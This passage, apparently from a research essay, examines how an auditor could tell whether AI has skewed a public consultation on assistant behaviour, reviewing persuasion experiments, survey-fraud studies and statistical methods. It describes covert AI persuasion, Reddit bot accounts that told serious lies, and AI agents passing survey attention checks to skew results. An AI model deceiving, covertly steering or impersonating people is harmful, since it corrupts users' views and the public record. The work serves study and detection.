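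This correction is only rough, because Bagchi and colleagues measured untrustworthiness differently from the original study and the periods didn't match exactly. A surge in election misinformation may also have hidden part of the effect of the emergency changes. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results, but they didn't report that the one they studied had changed.

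The argument then widened to include who had controlled the research. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, denied that the academics had let Meta control how they coded variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objected that relying on a platform's own classifications makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency changes.

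According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject the academics' study designs only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, and could not censor their findings. These protections didn't stop Meta from changing the feed.

UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) explains that the same changes affect a companion study published in July 2026. For three months, researchers removed posts by known untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users and found no measurable change in beliefs or attitudes. Because Meta had already reduced untrustworthy content in everyone's feed, the study tested the effect of reducing it further.

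Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company under study could make changes to influence the research, though they don't show that Meta made its changes for that reason. The fictional developer could give its sorting software unusually careful instructions while the auditor tests it, then return to the old ones for the next consultation. It could also make the software look better by giving the human team an impossible deadline.

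Before the comparison starts, the developer should log the software version, the instructions and the human team's working conditions, and should report any later change. The auditor should check the instructions against those in the logs of earlier consultations. Ideally, she would run the comparison on a consultation that ended before the developer knew she would audit it, using the software version and instructions recorded at the time.

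## Experiments on how far AI moves opinions and moral judgements

Researchers have randomly assigned thousands of people to conversations with AI and measured the effect on their views. An auditor can't rerun the conversations that respondents had with AI before the survey, but these experiments can help her judge whether AI could plausibly have moved the 100 people on whom the fictional majority depends.

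### AI that tries to persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI with human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

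| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI therefore moved the average rating by about 13 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, done eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even after practising against the AI that beat them, they trailed it by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them, and the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each type of persuader was. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

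Participants in such experiments may be telling researchers what they seem to want to hear. This is less likely in the fourth experiment, because it used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

An auditor can infer from these experiments that current AI can move opinion substantially in a single conversation, but not that it has moved her respondents' opinions. The researchers instructed the models to persuade and paid people to take part, whereas most people use an assistant for tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet or planning a holiday.

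She also shouldn't read a 13-point rise in average agreement as 13% of people changing sides. If everyone moved from 40 to 53, they would all cross the middle of the scale, but if everyone moved from 20 to 33, no one would. The fictional developer counts yes and no answers, so she needs effects measured the same way.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. They counted any support as 1 and opposition or indifference as 0. Talking to a chatbot that argued in favour raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was about 14 points.

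The size of the effect also depended on the model. On immigration, it ranged from 19 points for Grok 4 to 22 for Claude Sonnet 4. Instructions to rely on information reduced GPT-4.1's effect across the two issues from 17 points to 13, but slightly increased the effect of the other three models. An auditor therefore shouldn't apply an estimate for one company's model to another's, or even to the same model under different instructions.

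### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In November 2026, Kalla published a more realistic test, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

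Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no version of the policy question. The 21-point effect is more believable because it is close to the 20 points that Chen and colleagues found for immigration.

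The one-point estimate would have a margin of error of about four points either way if the three groups were equal in size and Kalla made no statistical adjustments. Adjusting for people's earlier answers usually narrows the margin. Even a five-point effect would be far below the 14 points AI would have needed to create the fictional majority, so on this evidence a few weeks of covert argument are unlikely to explain that majority.

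The result is reassuring about only one kind of influence. A chatbot that argues about economic policy only when the topic comes up may get few chances to do so, which could explain the small effect. The fictional developer's question is different because users see how an assistant handles opinions whenever they ask about a contested topic. More importantly, Kalla compared the hidden persuader with an ordinary chatbot, not with the absence of AI, so the experiment can't detect any influence that ordinary chatbots had on all three groups.

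Some evidence suggests that AI can move opinions without being told to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people had spoken conversations with AI, and their opinions shifted relative to a control group's even when the AI had no instructions to persuade. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested which features of a conversation make AI good at reducing belief in conspiracy theories. A version that gave relevant facts and counterarguments, but had no explicit aim of persuading, lowered belief by about 12 points. One that announced its aim to persuade lowered it by about 9. Neither was detectably weaker than the standard persuader, although the data are consistent with the announcement having weakened the effect by up to about six points.

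These findings suggest limits to two obvious safeguards. A developer might forbid its assistant from trying to persuade users about AI policy, or require it to disclose any such attempt. An auditor could verify either rule from the assistant's instructions and a sample of conversations, but neither would guarantee that users' views stayed the same. However, facts can refute a conspiracy theory, whereas they may do less to change a preference about how an assistant should behave, such as a preference for one that keeps its opinions to itself.

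### Deliberative polls as a substitute for the missing counterfactual

All these experiments measure how much people changed their views, but not whether they were right to change them. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) try to judge this in *DeliberationBench* by comparing AI's influence with that of a deliberative poll. Participants in such a poll answer a survey before and after they read balanced briefing materials and discuss the issues, so the change in their answers approximates the effect of informed reflection.

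The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Just over half came from a 2023 forum on AI chatbots. One was that chatbots should be "predictable and inoffensive by default", and others concerned which sources chatbots should cite and whose perspectives they should draw on. A developer would ask very similar questions in a value-setting process.

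They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average. The rest talked to the model about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

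For each proposal, the researchers compared the average shift after talking to AI with the average shift in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for both the political questions and the chatbot questions, but there was no evidence of it among people who had talked about travel. It therefore seems to result from something about discussing the issue, not just from using a chatbot.

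The deliberative polls had brought people's views closer together, but the AI conversations didn't. After talking to AI, the spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 points, though the difference from the travel group was not quite significant. The gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls but was essentially unchanged after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, but they didn't test this.

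#### Does the substitute work?

The argument for the benchmark goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can observe what the public would think without AI.
2. A deliberative poll changes people's views in a way that most of them could accept as legitimate, whatever conclusions they reach.
3. If AI moves views across many issues in the same directions as deliberative polls do, its influence resembles a legitimate one.
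4. Such influence is therefore acceptable unless someone finds a specific reason to object.

This helps an auditor because people who disagree about how chatbots should behave can still agree on a fair way to make up their minds. Hewitt and colleagues also make only a modest claim for it, warning developers not to train models to match the polls and accepting that AI could sometimes improve on deliberation.

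But like any baseline of informed reflection, the benchmark can't show whether capture occurred. If a deliberative poll would have raised support for the developer's rule from 50% to 52%, and AI raised it to 60%, both would move opinion in the same direction, but most of the rule's majority would still be due to AI.

The use of correlation makes this problem worse. The correlation between two sets of shifts is perfect whenever

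AI shift = a + b × poll shift,

for any value of a and any positive value of b. If b is 3, AI moves people three times as far as deliberation does on every proposal and still gets a perfect score. If a is 0.5, AI adds half a point of support to every proposal, including those that deliberation left unchanged. Suppose all the proposals in a consultation would give assistants more freedom. A model that pushed users towards every one of them by the same amount could then match the polls perfectly. Mixing proposals for and against freedom would expose this bias, because the same push would raise support for some and lower it for others. An auditor should also compare the sizes of the shifts, proposal by proposal.

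The auditor should look hardest at the proposal the developer plans to act on, because a match that is good across 65 proposals overall can still be bad on any one of them. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large divergences individually, and consider those that would benefit the model's developer especially worrying.

The polls will also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and other subjects on which the relevant information had changed since the last poll, and they expect to need new polls for many of the questions they kept. But participants in a new poll on chatbots will have been using them for years, and the organisers may have drafted the briefing materials with AI. The standard would then contain some of the influence it is supposed to measure. The 2023 forum is useful to an auditor because its opening survey recorded what 393 Americans thought about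 chatbots' behaviour when most people had barely used one.

#### Change that isn't influence

Hewitt and colleagues also report that a person's ratings before and after talking to AI differed by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. These figures don't measure AI's influence alone, because people who answer the same question twice rarely give exactly the same number, even if nothing has happened in between.

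Random variation alone could produce changes this large. If each answer differs from a person's settled view by a random error with a standard deviation of σ, and the errors follow a bell curve, the average difference between two answers is

2σ / √π ≈ 1.13σ.

An error of about 0.8 points would produce the 0.94 figure without any influence, and an error of about 1.15 would produce the 1.30. The net shift in a group's average avoids this problem because errors in opposite directions cancel out. An auditor should therefore rely on net shifts compared with a control group, and treat individual changes as an upper limit at best.

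### Moral judgements and the middle of the scale

Random variation causes a subtler difficulty in an experiment on moral views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight situations from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. After rating each situation, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the situation again. For four of the situations, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating without saying so. For the other four, it discussed a neutral topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight situations again.

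| Condition | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Ratings moved in both directions after people talked to the chatbot, and the changes lasted, but regression to the mean would look exactly like successful persuasion here. The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, so it always pushed towards the middle. Ratings tend to drift that way by themselves. Someone whose settled view of the manager is a 6 may answer 8 one day, and will probably give a lower number the next time.

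The neutral condition's steady average doesn't rule this out, because it combines high first ratings, which should drift down, with low ones, which should drift up, and these shifts can cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral situations by first rating. They compared the high ones with the situations where the chatbot argued for leniency, and the low ones with those where it argued for strictness. Immediately after the chats, only the ratings that the chatbot had tried to change had moved significantly.

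This is a good reply for the immediate effect, but it leaves a gap. After five minutes discussing the manager, a participant is more likely to reconsider her rating than one who has discussed cats and can repeat her earlier number. A reconsidered rating would tend to be closer to the middle even if the chatbot had argued for nothing. A neutral discussion of the same situation would have been a better control. Better still, the researchers could have chosen the chatbot's direction at random, whatever the first rating was.

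The reply is weaker when applied to the lasting effect. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted because the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same over the next two weeks. High ratings in the neutral condition fell over that period, which they accept as regression to the mean. But this means the gap between the two conditions narrowed, so the chatbot's effect could have been fading while regression held the lowered ratings down. For the stricter direction, the two conditions didn't differ significantly over those weeks.

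An auditor could cite the experiment as evidence that a short conversation can change moral judgements, at least briefly and among young, educated participants. The experiment doesn't prove that the changes last or, as the paper suggests, grow stronger with time.

### Why asking people about AI's influence doesn't work

After each chat, participants in Teng and colleagues' study also rated how likeable and how convincing the chatbot was. The persuading and neutral chatbots got similar scores on both. The researchers conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. This goes a little too far, because nobody asked participants directly and 53 people are too few to reveal a small difference. But an auditor couldn't have identified the persuading chatbot from these scores alone.

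Participants in Hewitt and colleagues' research rated some models as much more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others, and rated GPT-5 particularly low, yet all six models moved their views by similar amounts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

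People are somewhat better at detecting a chatbot's steering when researchers ask them about it directly. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) tested a shopping assistant that promoted a particular book. About 39% of participants did not recognise the steering. It also worked on those who did.

This matters because a survey question such as "Has AI changed your view on this?" is the easiest evidence for a developer to offer. About 44% of Hewitt and colleagues' participants said that talking to the AI had changed their views, but they had just finished a conversation on that subject. The fictional respondents would have to remember years of conversations and guess what they would have thought without them. If AI had shifted the views of 120 of them and 61% realised it, only 73 would say so, and an unknown number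 of others would credit AI with views they had reached on their own. The developer could use self-reports to find people worth interviewing, but the auditor shouldn't accept the number of self-reports as an estimate of AI's influence.

### Would an AI-free period help?

An experiment on the social network X suggests that a developer who asked respondents to stop using assistants for a month before the consultation would be acting too late to remove AI's influence. In a study published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions in a conservative direction on several subjects, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

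The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. The attitude shifts appear to have outlasted the return to a chronological feed for the same reason. This is an inference from two different groups, since nobody in the experiment switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back. This persistence may also help explain why Meta's 2020 experiments, which took the algorithm away from existing users, seemed to show that algorithms have little effect on people's politics.

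Chatbots differ from feeds, but their influence can also continue after people stop using them. An assistant might have recommended a newsletter that a respondent still reads, or persuaded a friend who still argues with her. A developer could therefore compare people's views before and after a month without AI, find no change, and wrongly conclude that AI had never influenced them.

The direct effects of conversations fade, but a month is not long enough for them to disappear. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size, and the effect of human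 persuaders was no longer detectable. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, only about 1% would remain after five months. The two experiments used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the fading slows down and that a small part of the effect may last a long time.

Both figures come from experiments in which people discussed an issue briefly. Someone who talks to an assistant every day may renew the effect before it fades, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest future research on repeated conversations. An AI-free period could still stop people from asking a chatbot the night before the survey how to answer it. An auditor should describe the period as a safeguard against that, and should ask how the developer checked that people kept to it.

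### Seven people or 147

An auditor can compare these results with the fictional consultation, where the majority disappears after a net shift of 100 of the 700 users. Applied to all 700, Kalla's one-point effect of hidden persuasion would shift only 7 people, far below that threshold. The 21-point effect of an open conversation would shift 147, enough to eliminate the majority.

| Assumed influence on the 700 users | People moved to yes | Support without AI |
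| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 7 | 59.3% |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 147 | 45.3% |

Neither effect is a limit on what happened to these respondents, so an auditor can't assume that the true figure lies between the two. The larger figure would apply only if all 700 users had been through an openly persuasive conversation, arguing for yes, shortly before the survey. Kalla points out that chatbots can't force anyone into such a conversation, and concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise expects influence to be harder to achieve in the real world than in a study. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the laboratory effects haven't carried over to the real world at all.

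Multiplying by 700 probably also exaggerates the effect, because Kalla's hidden persuader argued against the view each person already held. If the 21 points also describe people who started on the other side, they apply only to users who would have said no without AI. In the survey, 250 users still said no. If they are the 79% whom AI did not convert, about 316 users were originally opposed and AI converted about 66 of them, fewer than the 100 needed to create the majority. Converting 100 would have required a rate of about 29% (100 out of 350).

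Other differences could make the experiments understate AI's influence. Respondents had years of exposure instead of eight weeks, and some of what they learned from AI will have reached the 300 non-users too. Kalla's subject was an economic policy, on which many people already have firm opinions, whereas few have firm opinions about whether an assistant should share its views. And none of these experiments tested whether people come to prefer whatever their assistant already does, which seems the most likely influence here.

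The developer could test that directly by randomly giving half of a group of new users an assistant that shares its opinions and the other half one that doesn't, then asking both groups the consultation question after several months. About 200 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 14-point difference, while detecting a one-point difference would take about 39,000 in each. The auditor could then compare the tipping point with an effect measured on the consultation question and the developer's own assistant.

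## Population statistics as signs of AI influence

A test on new users can measure how an assistant affects them from now on, but not how years of AI use have already affected the public. An auditor might look for those earlier effects in population trends. She could check whether words that AI uses unusually often are spreading, whether opinions are growing more alike, whether attitudes are moving towards positions that models tend to express, and whether AI is answering surveys in people's place.

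Each of these trends is evidence of capture only if the auditor also has reason to think that AI caused it and that it changed enough answers to change the developer's rule.

### Borrowed words

The best evidence concerns vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) transcribed 737,083 hours of unscripted conversation for *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, whose latest version covers podcasts up to April 2026. They chose speech because writers can paste in AI text containing words they would never say. To find which words AI favours, they had GPT models edit texts written by people and compared the two versions. "Delve" ranked at or near the top for the early models.

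The researchers then estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never come out. They used a synthetic control, which here is a weighted average of words that the models neither favour nor avoid, chosen to closely match the use of "delve" before the release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcasts than the synthetic control predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The researchers also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, and found no rise on average in the words that the models favour after those dates.

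An auditor could use a synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without AI, but the method is harder to apply to moral values than to word use. A synthetic control for "delve" can draw on thousands of other English words. Only a few survey questions have been asked in the same form for decades, and it is hard to name a moral subject that people don't discuss with AI.

The trend extends beyond English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, tracked the 20 words that a GPT model most overused in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more common in news writing on average, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Some journalists will have used AI to write or edit their text, so these figures are weaker evidence about people's own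 vocabulary than the podcast data.

A change in people's vocabulary doesn't show that their values have changed. Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything about its vocabulary. So people can pick up words from AI without realising it, but they can start saying "mug" without changing their minds about anything. Similarly, a respondent who wants the assistant to "delve into both sides" may have picked up "delve" from AI but held that view for decades.

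Vocabulary is also an unreliable measure of how much text AI has written. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applied two methods to the same kind of text. One estimated AI's share of the 2026 abstracts at 33%, and the other at 72% or 81%, depending on the threshold the researchers set. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) classed 37.3% of Japanese grant abstracts from 2026 as AI-written, but the same method also flagged 13.7% of those from fiscal 2022, when very few researchers can have used generative AI. Without the 2022 baseline, an auditor would have accepted the full 37.3%.

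### Opinions growing more alike

If millions of people consult a few similar models, their opinions might converge, but the evidence so far is mostly about style. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) describes a University of Southern California study of scientific journals, local news and social media, which found that the diversity of writing styles fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. Similar style does not show similar opinions, since two columnists who polish opposite arguments with the same assistant can end up sounding alike. The evidence on style is also mixed, as Juzek cites a study of English news that found more AI vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenisation.

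When an auditor studies opinions directly, ratings on a scale and counts of the distinct arguments in people's written reasons are better measures of convergence than yes-or-no answers. The usual measure of spread on a yes-or-no question is p(1 − p), where p is the share saying yes. It falls from 0.25 to 0.24 when support rises from 50% to 60%, so any growing majority looks like convergence.

A real convergence would still be ambiguous, because the deliberative polls described earlier also brought people's views closer together, and developers would presumably welcome that kind of convergence. AI can also influence people without making their views converge. In Hewitt and colleagues' study, participants' views did not become more alike after they discussed the same issues with AI.

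AI could also make opinions appear to converge when nobody has changed their mind. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center that AI-generated respondents make some answers look nearly universal and exaggerate differences between demographic groups. If people let AI fill in their surveys, an auditor might see larger differences between groups and more agreement within each one.

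### Attitudes moving towards the models' positions

A drift in attitudes is closer to what the auditor cares about. She could ask the leading models the consultation question many times and, if they usually favour one answer, check whether public opinion has moved towards it.

However, public attitudes were changing long before chatbots, and they still change for other reasons. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of ways to study people's interactions with AI over time, cites research on political attitudes shifting on forums such as Reddit without any influence from language models. If the auditor examines 50 questions, about 25 might move in the models' direction by chance, so she should choose her questions before looking at the trends.

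The public may also influence the models. Developers train models on what people write and on what raters prefer, so models may move towards the public, which is the whole purpose of a value-setting process. When support for the fictional developer's rule rose from 600 to 700, the model and the majority agreed, but they would also have agreed if the process had worked perfectly and AI had influenced nobody. The auditor should therefore record the models' answers at the start of the period and check whether the public moved towards them afterwards. This rules out the simplest alternative, that the models just moved towards the public, though models and people could still be following the same cultural trend at different speeds.

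#### How large a shift could a survey detect?

Most national surveys are too small to detect a modest drift. Suppose the public is evenly split, and the auditor compares two separate random samples at the usual 5% significance level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d, she needs about this many people in each wave of the survey:

n ≈ 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 3.92 / d².

The 0.25 is the variance of an answer when opinion is evenly split. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. A shift of one percentage point means d = 0.01.

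| Shift in support | People needed in each wave |
| --- | --- |
| 1 point | about 39,000 |
| 2 points | about 9,800 |
| 5 points | about 1,600 |
| 10 points | about 390 |

With 1,000 people in each survey wave, the smallest shift an auditor could reliably detect is about six percentage points. Gradual shifts are harder to detect. If AI moves opinion by two points over three years, detecting the change from one year to the next would take about 88,000 people per wave. Comparing the first year with the last would take only 9,800, but elections, wars and scandals would also have more time to move opinion.

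When she does detect a shift, she cannot tell from the numbers alone what caused it. The rise from 600 to 700 is easily large enough to rule out chance, but a news story about a rival product could explain it just as well as the assistant's influence.

Large samples also don't protect against bad data. A 2025 report claimed that the share of people in England and Wales who attended church at least monthly had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024. The polling company YouGov had surveyed 19,101 adults in 2018 and 13,146 in 2024, according to CNN's Christopher Lamb, so sampling error on the four-point rise would have been only about 0.7 points. But YouGov later found fraudulent respondents in the 2024 data, at a higher rate than usual in some of the groups the survey had focused on, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. NatCen,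 which runs the long-established British Social Attitudes survey, found no such revival among the young. The fraudulent respondents may well have been people rather than AI, but they produced the kind of trend that an auditor might attribute to AI.

### AI answers in surveys and consultations

AI agents can now complete surveys by themselves. Westwood built one to test whether the usual safeguards would catch it (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, PNAS, 2025). The safeguards included instruction-following tasks, logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleth" questions, which most people can't answer but an AI can, so a correct answer suggests the respondent is an AI. The agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks and could systematically skew a survey's results (summarised in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*,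 2026).

Westwood's experiment shows that an agent can pass, but not how many agents are answering surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) address that question in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people in person. Some tests were useless because people failed them too. The five best included instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and measures of typing behaviour. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five, but every commercial agent with simple instructions did. On seven survey platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, not significantly different from the in-person rate, to 41% on a service using Amazon's MTurk.

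Most people who use AI on a survey probably don't hand over the whole task. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed this directly by matching 408 Prolific workers' donated ChatGPT histories to 712,930 survey submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions used it, and that share didn't rise in over three years. Five percent of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate of AI use could be higher, because three-quarters of the workers also regularly used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't collect.

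Indirect signs give much higher figures. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in one pilot survey on Prolific tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, though some of them may have been looking up a word. Similarly, the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research in which apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger by conflating distinct risks. One member of Rothschild's group works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer, but Sehgal and colleagues' data support their argument in Prolific's case.

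If 2% of respondents are AI agents that all say yes, an evenly split public will appear to favour the rule by 51% to 49%. Detecting this one-point shift takes 39,000 people per wave. Nobody's real opinion would have changed, so the auditor could conclude only that AI had corrupted the record of the public's views, not that it had influenced those views.

Removing suspicious answers can introduce a different bias. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. On the platform with the most failures, removing the flagged answers lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, fairly close to the average for people tested in person. If the flagged respondents were agents, removing their answers corrected the average. But some may have been real people who use AI and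 approve of it, and a developer consulting the public about AI shouldn't discard their views. An auditor should ask for the result with and without the flagged answers.

These figures come from paid surveys, and an open public consultation may be more exposed. Zhang and colleagues had an expert with full knowledge of their tests build an agent, and the tests never caught it. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so nobody would use it to earn money, but a campaigner would weigh that cost against the chance to change the result. In the fictional consultation, 200 invented yes answers could turn a tie among 800 real people into a majority of 600 to 400, for about $1,250.

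The better protection is to control who can answer. *Public opinion trends in American society*, a paper on long-running surveys, points out that AI respondents are a greater threat when participants volunteer than when researchers select them in advance, and that face-to-face interviews nearly eliminate the threat. A developer could interview a few hundred randomly selected people in person and compare their answers with its online results.

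### Designs that point more clearly to AI

An auditor can make a stronger case that AI changed people's opinions if it reached some people earlier than others. The auditor can compare the change in opinion in a place that got an assistant early with the change in a place that got it later. This cancels out any trend the two places share, but it assumes that opinion would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both. That assumption is more plausible for two neighbouring regions than for a rich country and a poor one.

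The vocabulary research shows staggered timing. In the Korean study, the vocabulary of English abstracts changed a year before that of the Korean abstracts for the same articles, and a preliminary comparison found similar changes in Vietnamese a year after the Korean ones. A single worldwide fashion in academic writing would not easily explain this sequence.

Comparing places takes even larger samples. With four groups of respondents instead of two, the auditor needs about 78,000 people per place in each wave to detect a one-point difference. Partial uptake also makes the difference between places smaller than AI's effect on its users. If 60% of people use AI in one place and 40% in the other, AI has to move its users by five points to create a one-point difference.

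An auditor needs an accurate measure of who uses AI, and online surveys may not provide one. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports that 92.7% of 2,002 adults recruited through Prolific had used a chatbot. It also cites a 2026 Ipsos study that put the UK figure at 58%. Differences in definitions and methods may explain part of the gap, but people who take surveys online are probably keener on technology than most. A developer that recruits 1,000 respondents this way may be consulting people who have had far more contact with AI than the country as a whole.

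Panels, which interview the same people repeatedly, need fewer respondents because each person serves as her own comparison. If the correlation between a person's answers in two waves is r, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − r. With r at 0.8, detecting a one-point shift would take about 7,800 people instead of 39,000 per wave. The auditor could also see whether people's views changed before or after they started using AI. However, people would still have chosen when to start using it, and long-serving panel members can become professional respondents who differ from everyone else.

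A panel would be much more informative if it recorded what members discussed with AI. *Long-term Measurements* notes that companies hold most of that data, but users can donate their chats, and Sehgal and colleagues have shown that researchers can link donated chats to survey records. A developer could invite panel members to donate theirs, then compare members who had discussed the consultation question with an assistant to those who hadn't. Members would not be randomly assigned to these groups, but the comparison would be more specific than one based only on whether someone uses AI.

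Service outages have the advantage that users don't choose their timing. They are usually too short to change attitudes, but they could help measure contamination. If respondents' written answers suddenly became shorter and more varied during an outage, and reverted when the service returned, the auditor could infer that many respondents had been using the service to write their answers. A ban lasting months might affect attitudes too, but users may switch to another product, and the political dispute behind the ban could itself change what people think about AI.

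All these designs benefit from data collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Such data exist for euthanasia but not for whether assistants should share their opinions. On that question, the auditor has to use the earliest surveys she can find as baselines, such as the 2023 forum on chatbots, and recognize that AI may already have influenced them slightly.

### Is AI persuasion visible outside experiments?

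Experiments suggest that AI can be highly persuasive, so some commentators have looked for its effects in real politics. Tadepalli finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 US midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. When one campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, only 1.7% of those contacted replied. Foreign governments have had little success either. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five operations, none of which had gained a real audience.

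Simon explains why laboratory results might not carry over outside the lab. Researchers pay participants to sit through a conversation, whereas a campaign has to win people's attention first. People with settled views are also harder to persuade. But he also cites an estimate that AI could persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching her, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. He guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional.

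Linch mentions one exception, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of their views. The accounts outperformed 98% of human users. The experiment was arguably unethical, and the accounts told serious lies, such as claiming to be a rape victim. The result fits Simon's explanation well, because users of that forum have already agreed to pay attention.

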